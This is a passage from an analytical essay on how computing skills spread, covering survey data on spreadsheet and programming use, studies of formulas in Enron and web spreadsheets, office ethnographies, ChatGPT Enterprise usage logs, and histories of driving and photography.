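The American figure of 16.4 per cent, or about 12.6 million people programming at work in 2003, is harder to believe. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005), the question was just "Do you do programming?", with no definition. Among computer users who had not finished high school, 11.4 per cent said yes. Some of them may have been writing spreadsheet macros, which are short programs that automate a task, but others may have meant setting up a cash register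 or a machine tool. The later European question, which asked about writing code in a programming language, is less open to such broad readings.

Men are more likely than women to program, even where women are ahead in other computer skills. In the American survey, women who used a computer at work were slightly more likely than men to do word processing (69.6 per cent compared with 65.5) but little more than half as likely to program (11.8 per cent compared with 21.4). The pattern was similar among European teenagers more than twenty years later. Girls were ahead of boys in word processing, but 10.0 per cent of girls and 19.8 per cent of boys had written code. The gap in programming ranged from 26.6 percentage points in Portugal to 0.2 in Bulgaria, and in Cyprus girls were ahead. Nothing about programming itself easily explains such large differences between countries. A later section covers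 the history of programming and why it remained a minority activity.

### Where few people use either program

In 2018, Russia had 51 spreadsheet users for every 100 word-processor users. Spain had 83, or 40 counting only users of advanced spreadsheet functions. Part of the gap between 51 and 83 probably comes from the question. The Russian table gives filtering, sorting, formulas and charts as examples of spreadsheet work, so someone who only kept a list may have answered no.

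Villagers used spreadsheets less than city people did, and lower computer use explains only part of the difference. In the previous year, 76.0 per cent of city people and 61.6 per cent of villagers had used a personal computer. If computer users in villages had been as likely to use spreadsheets as those in cities, 19 per cent of all villagers would have used them, but only 12.3 per cent did. By this calculation, lower computer use accounts for less than half of the 11-point gap between city and village. The rest may reflect a lack of office jobs, a lack of skill or both. The Kazan article recommends digital literacy courses in rural libraries and schools, which would help with skill but would not give a farm worker a reason to use a spreadsheet.

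The Russian figures also changed little over time. *Regional Problems Of Developing Digital Technologies In The Agricultural Sector* reports that between 2014 and 2019, the share of people aged 15 and over who worked with text editors rose from 38.1 to 40.4 per cent, and the share who worked with spreadsheets rose from 19.6 to 22.0 per cent. Over the same period, the share who connected and installed new devices more than doubled, from 7.2 to 15.3 per cent. People were learning to do new things with their equipment, but few were taking up spreadsheets. Five years is too short a period to prove that spreadsheet use had reached its ceiling, but it was growing very slowly from a fairly low level.

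In poorer countries, even simple computer tasks were rare. UNESCO's *Global Education Monitoring Report 2017/8 Summary* (2017) uses surveys from 2014 to 2016 that asked adults what they had done on a computer in the previous three months. Only 4 per cent of adults in Sudan and Zimbabwe had copied and pasted. In Egypt, Iran, Jamaica and Pakistan, 2 to 4 per cent had used a basic arithmetic formula in a spreadsheet. UNESCO gives no figures for word processing, so we cannot calculate the ratio for these countries.

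Limited access to computers restricts how many people in low-income countries can learn computer skills. According to the Broadband Commission's *2025 Broadband Advocacy Target 4*, 79 per cent of people in high-income countries had used a computer in the last three months, compared with 7 per cent in low-income countries. Where so few people use computers, most cannot learn to write spreadsheet formulas, however good the software or teaching, unless they learn on a phone.

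Access matters much less within Europe. UNESCO reports that 14 per cent of Danish adults could write a computer program, compared with 1 per cent of Bulgarians. In Italy, Germany and the Netherlands, about 75 women could use a basic spreadsheet formula for every 100 men who could.

### From activity to competence

All these figures record what people say they have done, which may differ from what they can do. Mass competence in spreadsheets would mean that more than half of all adults could write a formula. In Spain, 41.1 per cent of adults said they had used a spreadsheet in the previous three months, and 19.8 per cent said they had used its advanced functions. Someone who had only typed a simple sum might have answered yes to both questions or only to the first, so the share who had written a formula could be anywhere between the two figures. Even if every spreadsheet user could write a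 formula, a majority would require another 9 per cent of adults who could write one but had not used a spreadsheet in those three months. If only the users of advanced functions could write one, a majority would require another 30 per cent.

Word processing is much closer to the threshold. In Spain, 49.3 per cent of people had used a word processor in the previous three months, and adding just a few people who still know how but had not used one recently would bring the share who can write a letter above half. Some current users may be unable to correct and print a letter without help, but probably not many. Spain has therefore probably reached mass competence in word processing, but probably not in spreadsheet formulas.

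Official measures of digital skill set a much easier standard, so they do not settle the question. The European indicator, like the ITU's, requires only one reported activity in each of five areas: finding and judging information, communicating, creating content, solving problems and staying safe. Eurostat's *Skills for the digital age* (2024) reports that 56 per cent of people in the European Union had at least basic skills by this standard in 2023, ranging from 28 per cent in Romania to 83 per cent in the Netherlands.

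A person can meet this standard without opening a spreadsheet, because using a word processor also counts as creating content. In Spain, INE put 39.2 per cent of people in its "above basic" skills category in 2025. 19.8 per cent of the population had used advanced spreadsheet functions, so at least 49 per cent of the people in that category had not.

Across Europe, 80 per cent of highly educated people had at least basic digital skills, compared with 34 per cent of those with little or no formal education. The gap was 66 points in Portugal but only 12 in Estonia, so little schooling does not always go with weak digital skills. Some of the difference between countries may come from how many students and older people are in the less educated group.

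### Common skills and rare ones

Sending messages is nearly universal among internet users. In every country that reports this to the ITU, at least three-quarters of internet users have basic communication and collaboration skills, whatever share of the population is online. Basic skills in finding and judging information tend to be the next most common. Skills in creating content, solving problems and staying safe vary much more, even between countries with similar levels of internet use.

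People within the same country also differ in these areas. The ITU found that rural internet users match urban ones in communication but are well behind in creating content and solving problems. Education is the strongest predictor of digital skills. National income has little to do with communication skills, but people in poorer countries are less likely to be online, and those who are online are less skilled in the other areas. A messaging app has a few obvious functions, its users learn from the friends they write to, and people can go online for years without needing to do anything harder.

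The ITU finds no clear gap in digital skills between men and women who use the internet, which seems to contradict UNESCO's figures on spreadsheet formulas. The results probably differ because the ITU sets a lower bar. It counts anyone who has done one simple task in an area as having basic skills there, even if they couldn't write a formula. The ITU also leaves out people who are offline, and the two organisations' figures cover different countries and years.

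Since 2020, 88 countries have sent the ITU some figures on digital skills, but only 48 have sent comparable figures on skill levels. In the countries that report, the median share of people online is 90 per cent, so digital skills are probably lower worldwide than in these countries.

### What people managed in a test

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested what adults could do on a computer in several rounds between 2012 and 2017. People who could use a mouse and scroll through a page got practical problems to solve on screen. The World Economic Forum's *The four levels of computer skills* summarises the results.

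| Result | What it means | Percentage of adults |
|---|---|---|
| No computer test | Had never used a computer | 10 |
| No computer test | Had used a computer but chose to take the test on paper | 9.6 |
| Failed the basic test | Could not manage tasks such as using a mouse or scrolling | 4.7 |
| Below level 1 | Could do very simple tasks, such as sorting emails into existing folders | 14.2 |
| Level 1 | Could solve a problem with email or a browser and little navigation | 28.7 |
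| Level 2 | Could work across several pages and programs | 25.7 |
| Level 3 | Could solve problems that took many steps and operations | 5.4 |

One level 2 task was to find requested information in a spreadsheet and email it to the person who asked. Only 31 per cent of adults reached level 2 or higher. This task is still easier than the standard for mass competence, because it involves finding a figure in someone else's spreadsheet rather than calculating a new one.

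The test shows that about 15 per cent of adults had no computer experience or failed the basic tasks. Another 10 per cent chose the paper test, so their ability is unknown. They had told the interviewer that they had used a computer, and they may have been nervous, in a hurry or more comfortable with a pencil. The World Economic Forum therefore goes too far when it adds the first three rows together and concludes that almost a quarter of adults could not use a computer.

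The results also show that self-reported computer use can overstate skill. About one in twenty people who had used a computer could not manage a mouse or a scroll bar, but a survey that asked only about use would have counted them all as users. In Russia, 72.4 per cent of people had used a personal computer in the previous year, but *Main directions of popularization of electronic state and municipal services* reports that only 26 per cent of people of working age could solve problems in a "technologically rich environment", which is almost exactly the OECD's name for the skill it tested.

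UNESCO compared Eurostat's self-reports with the OECD's test results and found that the two were correlated, more closely for simple skills than for advanced ones. Self-reports are therefore a reasonable guide to how many people can do basic tasks. They are least reliable for the skills that differ most between people, including formulas and programming. Tests measure those skills better, but they are expensive, so most countries rely on self-reports.

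### Why the 2023 test does not continue the series

For its next survey, the OECD replaced the computer problems with a test of "adaptive problem solving". *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* describes this as defining a problem, finding the relevant information and applying a solution in a range of settings. A driver who plans a new delivery route after a road closes is using this skill, with or without a computer. The harder questions change while people work on them. At level 2, the changes are easy to see and come one at a time. At level 3, people must handle frequent changes and several goals at once, and at level 4 the changes may be hidden or force them to start again.

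On average in 2023, 7.7 per cent of adults scored below level 1, 21.5 per cent at level 1, 38.5 per cent at level 2, 27.3 per cent at level 3 and 5.0 per cent at level 4. Comparing these results directly with the earlier ones can lead to opposite conclusions. The share of adults in the top two levels was 31 per cent in the first survey and 32 per cent in 2023, which looks like no progress in a decade, but the share at level 1 or below fell from 43 to 29 per cent, which looks like a large improvement.

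Neither conclusion is sound. The two tests measure different skills, so level 2 in one does not correspond to level 2 in the other. The first survey also gave no level to the quarter of adults who did not take or did not pass the basic computer test, whereas the 2023 levels cover all adults. Many of that quarter would probably have been placed near the bottom. We therefore cannot tell from the OECD results whether adults became better at using computers between 2012 and 2023.

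The 2023 survey does help show whether weak arithmetic keeps people from writing formulas. On average, 75 per cent of adults reached at least level 2 in numeracy, at which people can carry out calculations with several steps. Spain's average score was 250 points, compared with 263 for the OECD, so its share is probably lower. Even so, far more Spaniards can probably do such a calculation than the 19.8 per cent who had used advanced spreadsheet functions. Weak arithmetic must stop some people, but most of those who do not use the functions probably know enough mathematics to write a simple formula.

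## What people do with the tools they have: files, usage logs and office studies

Saved files and usage logs show what people do on a computer without relying on their memory or on how they understand a survey question. A spreadsheet shows whether anyone put a formula in it, and an AI company's servers keep a record of the messages its users send. Researchers have examined hundreds of thousands of spreadsheets and millions of messages. The share of spreadsheets that contain a formula depends mostly on where the files came from.

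### Published files and emailed files

Barik, Lubick and colleagues (2015), in *FUSE*, searched 26.8 billion web pages that the non-profit Common Crawl had copied between the summer of 2013 and the end of 2014. They found about 719,000 spreadsheets and removed exact duplicates, which left 249,376. Only 7.0 per cent of those contained a formula.

They compare this with 59.4 per cent of the spreadsheets from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The legal investigation made its staff's emails public, and Hermans and Murphy-Hill (2014), in *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails*, extracted the attachments from the mailboxes of 130 employees. These included 51,572 Excel files, of which 16,189 were distinct and 15,770 were readable. Hermans and Murphy-Hill found formulas in 9,120 of the readable files, or 57.8 per cent. The difference between the two Enron figures is too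 small to matter here.

The web sample probably makes formulas look rarer than they are. People who publish a spreadsheet usually want others to read the figures, so they may remove the calculations first or export the numbers from a database. More than half of the web addresses in the collection ended in .org or .gov, which suggests that it held many official statistics and very few household budgets. Technical problems explain less of the low figure. The archive did not keep files larger than 1 MB, but only 2.3 per cent of Enron's files were that large. The researchers' software could not read 28,616 of the web files, but even if all of them had contained formulas, the share would have been only about 17 per cent.

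The Enron sample is biased in the other direction. Its files come from one company whose business involved a lot of calculation. Hermans and Murphy-Hill quote a job advertisement for a trader that listed advanced Excel skills as essential and trading experience only as "a plus". Staff also emailed the files that colleagues needed to check or update, while a list that someone kept for their own use would have stayed on their computer. The researchers removed only identical copies, so a budget that somebody revised every week could count as a new file each time.

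Near-copies are a serious problem in EUSES, an older spreadsheet collection published in 2005. Researchers gathered the files mainly by searching Google for words such as "finance". *Kale* (2026), a paper on a new spreadsheet design, started with 4,233 EUSES files and kept 1,726 after removing duplicates and files with only minimal differences.

Some other collections fall between the web and Enron, and some fall outside that range. McDaid, MacRuairi and colleagues (2011), in *Spreadsheets in Financial Departments*, scanned the shared drives of two finance departments, so the sample did not depend on staff publishing files or choosing them for an email. The researchers do not report how many files had formulas, but the share with the SUM function, which adds up a group of cells, gives a minimum. Bendre, Venkataraman and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Holistic Integration of Spreadsheets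 with Databases*, examined a small set of administrative sheets from an academic institution.

| Collection | Source of the files | Number examined | Per cent with a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSE | Public web, 2013–14 | 249,376 files | 7.0 |
| EUSES | Mostly web searches, up to 2005 | 4,447 files | 44.1 |
| Enron | Email attachments, 2000–01 | 15,770 files | 57.8 |
| Finance department of a government-sector company | Shared drive | 12,161 files | at least 65.9 |
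| Finance department of a food wholesaler | Shared drive | 53,645 files | at least 70.5 |
| Academic administration | Internal records | 636 sheets | 91 |

FUSE's figure of 7 per cent is uncertain even for the public web. Bendre and colleagues also took two samples from the web and found formulas in 29 and 42 per cent of the sheets. One sample came from a search engine and the other from a general crawl, so the collection method does not fully explain why FUSE's figure is so much lower. A few websites that each published thousands of similar data tables could have lowered it.

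None of these percentages is a share of people. The first finance department had about 10 staff and more than 12,000 files, and the second had up to 20 staff and more than 50,000 files. One busy accountant can therefore outweigh hundreds of people who each keep a single list. Surveys count each person once. In Spain, about half of the survey respondents who had used a spreadsheet said they had used its advanced functions.

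### Tables without calculations

In *How Trello is different* (2012), a post on the blog Joel on Software, Joel Spolsky recalls visiting customers in about 1993, when he worked on Microsoft's Excel team. The team thought of Excel as a tool for financial models, in which a user changes an assumption and sees the effect on the results. They visited dozens of customers in two weeks, and almost all of them were using Excel to make tables without formulas. The few they could find who did calculations were banks.

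One man at a large utility company had to record each week's injuries at ten sites. There were never any, so he opened an Excel spreadsheet that listed the sites with a zero beside each, typed in the date, printed a copy and put it in a binder. A word processor could have done this, but Excel already had the rows and columns.

Spolsky concludes that "Most Excel users never enter a formula" and that the grid matters more than the calculation. This would explain why Lotus Improv failed, as the rival program was very good at calculations but poor at making tables. It would also explain how spreadsheets could become almost as common as word processors in offices while formulas did not.

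Barik and colleagues cite the story as consistent with their own low figure, but both pieces of evidence are weak, for different reasons. Spolsky wrote nearly twenty years after the visits, gives no count and does not say how the team chose the customers. His post also promotes Trello, a program for making lists, so he had a reason to remember that people mostly wanted lists. The finance departments are a clear exception, as Spolsky's banks were. The safest reading is that many people use spreadsheets only for tables, but nobody has measured from files how many.

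Testing AI on spreadsheet tasks may give researchers a misleading picture of how people use spreadsheets. *Back to the Future* (2026) turned files from Enron and FUSE into nearly 3,000 tasks for AI systems, about two-thirds of which involve formulas. A system that did well on these tasks would be good at working with formulas, which many users never attempt.

### A few functions do most of the work

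People who do write formulas mostly write simple ones. Hermans and Murphy-Hill studied the 9,012 Enron files whose formulas did more than copy a value from another cell. They counted +, -, * and / as functions, along with named ones such as SUM. The table below gives the share of these files that used some of the most common functions.

| Function | What it does | Per cent of files |
|---|---|---|
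| SUM | Adds up a group of cells | 72.0 |
| + | Adds two values | 61.8 |
| − | Subtracts | 54.0 |
| IF | Gives one result or another, depending on a condition | 20.3 |
| AVERAGE | Finds the mean | 9.8 |
| VLOOKUP | Finds an entry in a table and returns a value from its row | 8.5 |

In 44 per cent of the files, the formulas used only SUM and the four arithmetic signs. In 76 per cent, they used only functions from the 15 most common. Excel offered 329 functions at the time, and 195 of them did not appear in the collection. By April 2024 it had 674 (*Auto-Formula*, 2024), far more than most of these users needed.

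The formulas were also short and repetitive. Jansen (2015), in *Enron versus EUSES*, found that the median Enron file with formulas had 128 of them but only 14 different ones, because people write a formula once and copy it down a column. The median formula referred to two other cells, and 35 per cent of formulas only repeated the value of another cell. The EUSES files were similar, although the two collections shared only six of their 15 most common functions. The less common functions seem to depend on the user's trade.

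Formulas elsewhere may be harder. *Auto-Formula* reports that more than 43 per cent of the formulas in its sample combined several functions, whereas at least three-quarters of those in Jansen's did not. The two studies may have counted functions differently. But even if the higher figure is right, a person who learned SUM and basic arithmetic could have built almost half of the Enron files that contain formulas. For such work, the size of the program cannot be the main obstacle to learning it.

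Few spreadsheets used advanced features. A pivot table groups and totals a long list automatically, and an array formula does several calculations at once on a block of cells. *The use of Charts, Pivot Tables, and Array Formulas* (Jansen and Hermans, 2018) found pivot tables in 1.5 per cent of Enron files and 0.4 per cent of EUSES files, and array formulas in about 1.2 per cent of each. Charts were more common, at 11 and 8 per cent. Even in the two finance departments, only 2.7 and 4 per cent of files had a pivot table, and 4 and 3 per cent had a macro.

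Pivot tables may be rare for reasons other than difficulty, since many files contain no long list to summarise and one pivot table can serve a whole department. Array formulas had the additional problem that users had to enter them with a special key combination that most people did not know. Sixty per cent of them calculated a total or average under several conditions, and Microsoft later added ordinary functions for that job. A feature can therefore be rare because its design is awkward, even when people need what it does.

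Skilled users had gaps in their knowledge too. Only 47 Enron files contained functions that users had written themselves, and in several of these the function joined pieces of text, which Excel could already do.

### Errors that a scan can see

Excel displays an error code when a formula cannot produce a result, such as #DIV/0! when it would have to divide by zero. Hermans and Murphy-Hill found at least one error code in each of 2,205 Enron files, or 24 per cent of those with formulas. Of the distinct formulas that failed, 59 per cent supplied a value to at least one other formula, so the error could spread.

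The share of spreadsheets that show an error code differs from the share that contain a mistake, because some codes are harmless. A formula for average sales per customer shows #DIV/0! until somebody enters the first customer, and the spreadsheet's author may have expected that. About one file in ten showed #REF!, which is harder to excuse because it means that a formula refers to a cell that no longer exists.

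The scan also misses the most dangerous mistakes. If someone adds up only the first 19 rows of a 20-row list, Excel shows a total that looks normal. To find such an error, a researcher has to know what the author intended, which the file seldom records. The true share of Enron files with a mistake could be higher or lower than 24 per cent.

### Acts and abilities

A file shows what someone did, which may be much less than they could do. An economist who writes programs every day may keep a guest list with no formulas. It is just as easy to overestimate someone's skill, because a file full of complicated formulas may belong to a person who has only typed numbers into it. The collections also leave out people who opened Excel, were baffled and went back to a calculator, although these people matter most for explaining why a skill stops spreading. To learn how people start and who helps them,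 researchers have to visit them and ask.

### How a beginner gets started

At the end of the 1980s, Bonnie Nardi and James Miller of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories interviewed eleven people in their homes and offices for *The spreadsheet interface* (1990). They asked everyone the same open-ended questions, looked through each person's spreadsheets on the screen and collected examples. The interviews came to about 335 pages of transcript.

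They argue that a beginner has to understand only that a cell can hold a value that changes and that a function relates the values of different cells. To add up eight numbers in column C, a user writes SUM(C1:C8). In an ordinary programming language of the time, the user would have needed a variable for the total, another to count the numbers, and a loop to go through them. Most of the people they interviewed normally used fewer than ten functions, which is consistent with the Enron files from a decade later.

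The grid also helps, because someone planning a budget can use its rows and columns instead of inventing a structure. One user, given the pseudonym Jeremy, had to write business plans for joint ventures with foreign companies. Programmers were available, but he found it easier to build the spreadsheets himself because he discovered which variables mattered as he worked. He often thought he had finished and then saw from the table that he had forgotten something.

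Jeremy could not have delegated the task at the start, because he did not yet know what it was and so could not have explained it. People may therefore have a reason to learn a tool themselves when their problem is vague, even if an expert works nearby.

Nardi and Miller think the greatest advantage of spreadsheets is that they motivate people. After a few hours, a beginner has a small program that works on a problem they care about, and can add to it slowly. An accountant they call Jennifer had used spreadsheets for about five years. She could write conditions inside other conditions and make simple macros, but had not yet learned to repeat an operation across a block of cells. Someone with that gap could do very little in most programming languages.

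The two researchers did not time anyone's first hours with a spreadsheet, however, and they sought out active spreadsheet users. None of the users they asked about the drawbacks of spreadsheets mentioned difficulty with formulas, but people who had found formulas too difficult would probably have stopped using spreadsheets and so would not have been in the study.

### Local experts

*Twinkling lights and nested loops* (1991) describes how people share work on spreadsheets. Nardi and Miller interviewed six users and three specialists from the software industry, and also drew on notes about two more users. They had planned to speak to one user at a time, but husbands, wives and colleagues kept joining in because the spreadsheets were partly theirs.

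The paper divides people into three groups by skill. Non-programmers have little or no training in programming, programmers have a great deal, and "local developers" fall in between. Local developers know some applications well, are willing to read the manual, and act as the office's local experts, helping the people around them.

Most of the examples follow a similar course, in which the person who knows the subject builds the basic spreadsheet and somebody else adds the difficult parts:

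- **Betty** was the chief financial officer of a company with eight employees. She laid out her own spreadsheets and wrote the basic formulas. Her husband Buzz, a professional programmer, helped with graphs and complex formulas and taught her new features when her work called for them.
- **Louis**, a semi-retired engineer in his seventies, analysed test data for new radar designs. He had about a year's experience with the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 and none with any other software. Almost everything he knew came from his son, and he hardly looked at the manual.
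- **Laura**, an accountant with a staff of eight, received budget templates from her manager, who had already put in the formulas. She and her staff filled in the estimates for their own areas, which took judgement about sales and costs but little skill with the software.
- **Ray** ran a corporate finance department. He had taken an advanced course that covered macros, but he asked a programmer in customer support to write the ones he wanted, because he preferred to spend his time on forecasts.

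Spreadsheets make this kind of help easy to give. Buzz could look at Betty's table, see what she was trying to do and write the one formula she was missing. With conventional software, she would have had to describe the whole program to him before he could start. Ray's spreadsheets contained macros that he had not written but perhaps could have, which again shows that a file is weak evidence of its owner's ability.

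### A competent organisation with few experts

These examples suggest that an organisation can be competent with a tool even when most of its members are not. Ray had seven staff. He designed a template for their spending targets, the programmer built menus for entering the data, and each staff member supplied figures for the departments they knew. Most of the eight probably couldn't have written a macro, but the department could still produce forecasts that depended on macros. However, each template an expert shares gives colleagues less reason to learn the tool themselves.

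It is unclear how many experts an office needs. *Measuring Spreadsheet Formula Understandability* (2012) reports that half of the frequent Excel users surveyed at Robeco, a Dutch investment company, classified themselves as "power users", a category whose definition included helping colleagues build and correct spreadsheets. That share is surprisingly high, but it relies on self-ratings and excludes staff who seldom opened Excel. Local experts may be much more common in finance than in schools or small shops.

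Relying on experts has drawbacks that Nardi and Miller say little about. Someone who cannot read a formula cannot easily tell when it is wrong. In the food wholesaler's finance department, McDaid and colleagues found that a daily bank report fed figures, directly or through other files, to more than 250 workbooks, so a mistake in it could have reached all of them. They also found many links to files that had moved or no longer existed. Some of these links were probably left over from work that nobody needed any more, but a new employee would have had trouble telling which.

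The argument applies best to people who have colleagues. Louis had a helpful son, but many people who work alone or have no job have nobody to ask. Outside offices, people have few tasks that need a spreadsheet, and the lack of help may be another reason they use spreadsheets so much less than word processors.

This evidence comes from a handful of college-educated people whom the researchers found through personal referrals. It is good evidence that people share the work and of how they do it. Nardi and Miller write that shared development was the rule, but their evidence supports this only for the homes and offices they visited. The Enron emails offer some support on a larger scale. About 6 per cent of them, roughly 100 a day, had a spreadsheet attached, and some explained to the recipient how the calculations worked.

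### ChatGPT in organisations

For generative AI, usage logs can replace saved files. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed records from ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that an organisation buys and manages for its staff. The data cover organisations that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2026. All five researchers worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, which gave them access to records that outsiders cannot check. They used software to sort the messages by task, and no researcher read individual messages.

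Among American public companies, adopters had a median of 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for other companies, and their median revenue was about eleven times as high. Within the same industry, companies in the top quarter by revenue were about 7 percentage points more likely to adopt. Adopters also tended to have spent more per employee on research and on overheads such as sales and administration, which the researchers treat as a sign of investment in how the company works. That would fit the theory that a general-purpose technology needs complements. But the link with overheads was half as strong, and no longer statistically significant, when the researchers left out technology and research-heavy industries.

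Some of the size gap may come from the product, because central management is more useful to a company with thousands of staff than to one with twenty. The researchers removed known customers of OpenAI's other products from the comparison group but could not see who was using a competitor's AI. The figures are therefore a better measure of who buys this version of ChatGPT than of AI use in general.

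Larger companies were more likely to have the tool, but among companies that had adopted it, the larger ones had a smaller share of staff using it in a given week. Counting only adopting firms would therefore make the largest companies look furthest ahead, although they would look furthest behind in users per employee.

The researchers could see at least some job titles at 1,764 organisations and looked at one week of use in each, six months after adoption. At the average organisation, managers and directors made up 24 per cent of that week's users, executives about 10 per cent, and engineers and other technical staff about 11 per cent, so technical departments were not the main users.

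These percentages do not show which groups are most likely to use the tool, because the researchers did not know how many people in each group an organisation employed. If managers make up 24 per cent of users, they are less likely than others to use the tool if they are 30 per cent of the staff, but far more likely if they are only 10 per cent. Many users also had no usable job title.

The number of messages per user is easier to interpret. Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same organisation, while managers and executives sent fewer. Junior staff may simply have more tasks that suit a chatbot. They may also be using it for senior colleagues who ask them for a draft or a summary, in which case they would be acting as local experts. The logs identify only the person who typed each message, so they can't show how often this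 happens.

**What they use it for.** At 973 organisations, the researchers could sort messages into 60 kinds of task. In the week they examined, more than half of users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half with technical digital work. Large shares also used it for research, planning, legal questions and data analysis. Messages were concentrated in fewer kinds of task than users were, and much of the volume came from writing, technical work and drafting messages.

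Most messages went to similar tasks in every industry, though some uses varied. Financial and tax questions, for example, were much more common in finance and insurance. The spreadsheets showed a similar pattern, with SUM and basic arithmetic common almost everywhere and the rarer functions varying by trade. The comparison is loose because a category such as "technical writing" can include both a two-line note and a long manual.

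The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Organisations that had already adopted it by June 2025 accounted for about half of the increase, and the amount it produced for them grew about fourfold. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment". A company that has bought access still has to find out where the tool is useful, get more of its staff to use it and change its procedures to suit. Companies had to do the same work of co-invention when they replaced their mainframes.

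Buying ChatGPT accounts for staff is an even easier first step than adding a server was in the 1990s. A large company can do this without changing any procedures, so it is less surprising that large companies took an early lead.

The growth figures are weaker support for the idea that organisations were learning. Use accelerated in all of them at the same time, in early 2026, whereas early adopters should have sped up before late ones if each organisation had been gradually discovering new uses. The researchers take this as a sign of developments that affected all customers at once. A better version of the product is an obvious candidate. Longer answers would also raise the amount of text without any change in how people worked. To tell whether organisations were learning, researchers would need to know what happened to the answers outside the chat window, and whether the people who received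 them could tell good ones from bad.

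## Case histories: driving, photography, typing, shorthand and programming

Driving, photography, typing, shorthand and programming all began as work for specialists. In countries such as the United States and Britain, most adults now drive, take photographs and type. Hardly anyone learns shorthand any more, and programming has grown for sixty years without becoming common. Photography spread largely because machines took over its hardest steps. This is a popular explanation for why skills spread, but it accounts for only part of the spread of driving and very little of the spread of typing.

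### Driving with and without an automatic gearbox

In 1910, motorists started their engines by turning a crank hard at the front of the car. The crank could kick back and break an arm or a jaw, and according to the engineering magazine IEEE-USA InSight, it kept some people, especially women, from driving. Cadillac introduced an electric starter in 1912, and other makers quickly copied it, according to *Cadillac Engine, 1913*, a page from The Henry Ford museum. History Nebraska estimates that women made up perhaps 5 per cent of American drivers at the start of the 1910s, and 20 per cent or more in many places ten years later.

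The timing is consistent with the electric starter having helped, but cars were also getting much cheaper. Ford built more than two million Model Ts, the best-selling car of the decade, before it offered an electric starter on them in 1919. People who lived with the same car also did not all learn to drive it. The historian Katherine Parkin, in *Women at the Wheel*, cites a finding that 81 per cent of country boys in Missouri drove, compared with 46 per cent of rural girls. Brothers and sisters presumably had the same cars at home, so the difficulty of the controls cannot explain much of that gap. Families' different expectations of sons and daughters probably explain much of it.

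The automatic gearbox, which General Motors began selling in 1939, meant drivers no longer had to work a clutch pedal or choose a gear. Americans took to it quickly. Curbside Classic, a motoring history site, cites trade figures showing that nearly 80 per cent of American-built cars had one in the 1957 model year and 90 per cent in 1969.

But most Americans could already drive by then. The Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026) counts 59 million licensed drivers in 1949, a little over half of the population aged 16 and over. Some states still issued licences without a test, so the share who could drive well is less certain. Most of these drivers must have learned to change gear by hand, because automatic gearboxes had been on sale for only ten years and the war had stopped civilian car production for more than three of those years.

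Britain is a clearer case because automatics became common there so late. The AA's *Automatic driving tests hit record high as EV transition reshapes learner market* (2026) reports that learners took about 4 per cent of driving tests in automatic cars in 2007/08 and 29.4 per cent in 2025/26. Munoz (2025), in *Numbers Don't Lie*, says that 86 per cent of new British cars had a manual gearbox in 2001. Munoz's American figure for the same year, 28 per cent, is about three times the Department of Energy's 9 per cent, so the exact shares are doubtful, but the test figures also suggest that manuals were dominant in Britain in the 2000s.

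British women learned to drive in large numbers during this period of manual gearboxes. The National Travel Survey's *Driving licence holding and vehicle availability* found that 69 per cent of men and 29 per cent of women had a full licence in 1975/76. By 2010 the figures were 80 and 66 per cent. In the United States, women held 39 per cent of licences in 1963 and just over half in 2005. British women made a similar advance without the automatic gearbox, which is a reason to doubt that it caused the American rise.

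A better explanation is that women had more reasons to drive and more cars to drive. Walsh's *On the Road to Increased Female Labor Participation in the United States* links the post-war increase first to suburban life, where running a household required a car, and then to paid work. In Britain, the share of adults living in a household with a car rose from 59 per cent in the mid-1970s to 80 per cent in 2010.

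The British survey also asked people without a licence why they had not learned to drive. A third said that family and friends drove when necessary, and 31 per cent said that driving did not interest them. So lifts are a more workable substitute for learning than the comparison with spreadsheet formulas might suggest, at least for a minority. Among those aged 17 to 20, the most common reason was the cost of learning, which 54 per cent mentioned. Making cars easier to drive, for example with better gearboxes, would have done little for either group.

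Skills also spread as generations replace each other. About half of American women aged 80 and over had a driving licence in 2004, and more than 70 per cent had one in 2024. Few of them can have learned in their seventies, so the share rose mainly because women who had learned when young replaced women who had never learned.

Drivers no longer crank the engine or adjust the ignition timing by hand, and in most new cars they do not change gear. They still have to steer, judge speeds and gaps, and guess what other people on the road are about to do. These remain hard enough that more than half of the British tests taken in automatics in 2025/26 ended in failure. (Learners who find driving difficult may be more likely to choose an automatic, which would lower its pass rate.)

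### Kodak's button and the one-dollar camera

Photography fits the popular explanation better. Photographers using the wet plates of the mid-nineteenth century had to coat a sheet of glass with chemicals, expose it while it was wet and develop it at once. Anyone working outdoors needed a wagonload of darkroom supplies, according to Vintage Camera Digest. Dry plates came next and let photographers delay the developing, but somebody still had to do it.

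George Eastman's 1888 Kodak relieved people of the "technical knowledge and labor" of developing, according to Wellesley College's *Kodak and the Dawn of Amateur Photography*. The George Eastman Museum's *Two rare rolls of early Kodak film* says the camera cost $25, loaded with film for a hundred pictures. The owner posted the whole camera back to the factory, which developed the film, made the prints and put in a new roll for $10. According to The History Blog, the user only had to pull a string to set the shutter, aim and press a button.

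Developing film was still hard, but Kodak's customers could delegate it to the company's employees, much as Ray the finance manager delegated his macros. Ray needed a programmer he could talk to, whereas one factory could develop anybody's film without knowing who was in the pictures.

Ease of use alone was not enough to make photography popular. EBSCO's *Kodak Introduces Brownie Cameras* says that the company had sold 100,000 Kodaks by the mid-1890s, half of them in Europe. In 1900 it introduced the Brownie, a one-dollar cardboard camera, and by the end of 1901 it had sold almost 250,000 of them. The Brownie was no simpler to use than the camera of 1888, so the jump in sales must owe more to price and advertising. DPLA's *Photography for Everyone* notes that Kodak aimed much of its marketing at children and advertised in popular magazines, whereas earlier camera makers had advertised only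 in journals for professionals and hobbyists.

Ordinary photographers no longer had to coat plates, and developing moved into factories and shops. They still had to focus and set the exposure until cameras automated those tasks too. Users still choose what to photograph and when to press the button. Photography is now a mass skill if its central task is getting a recognisable picture of one's family, but not if it is turning a sheet of glass or film into a print, which most people still cannot do, as in 1880.

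### Why typing spread and shorthand did not

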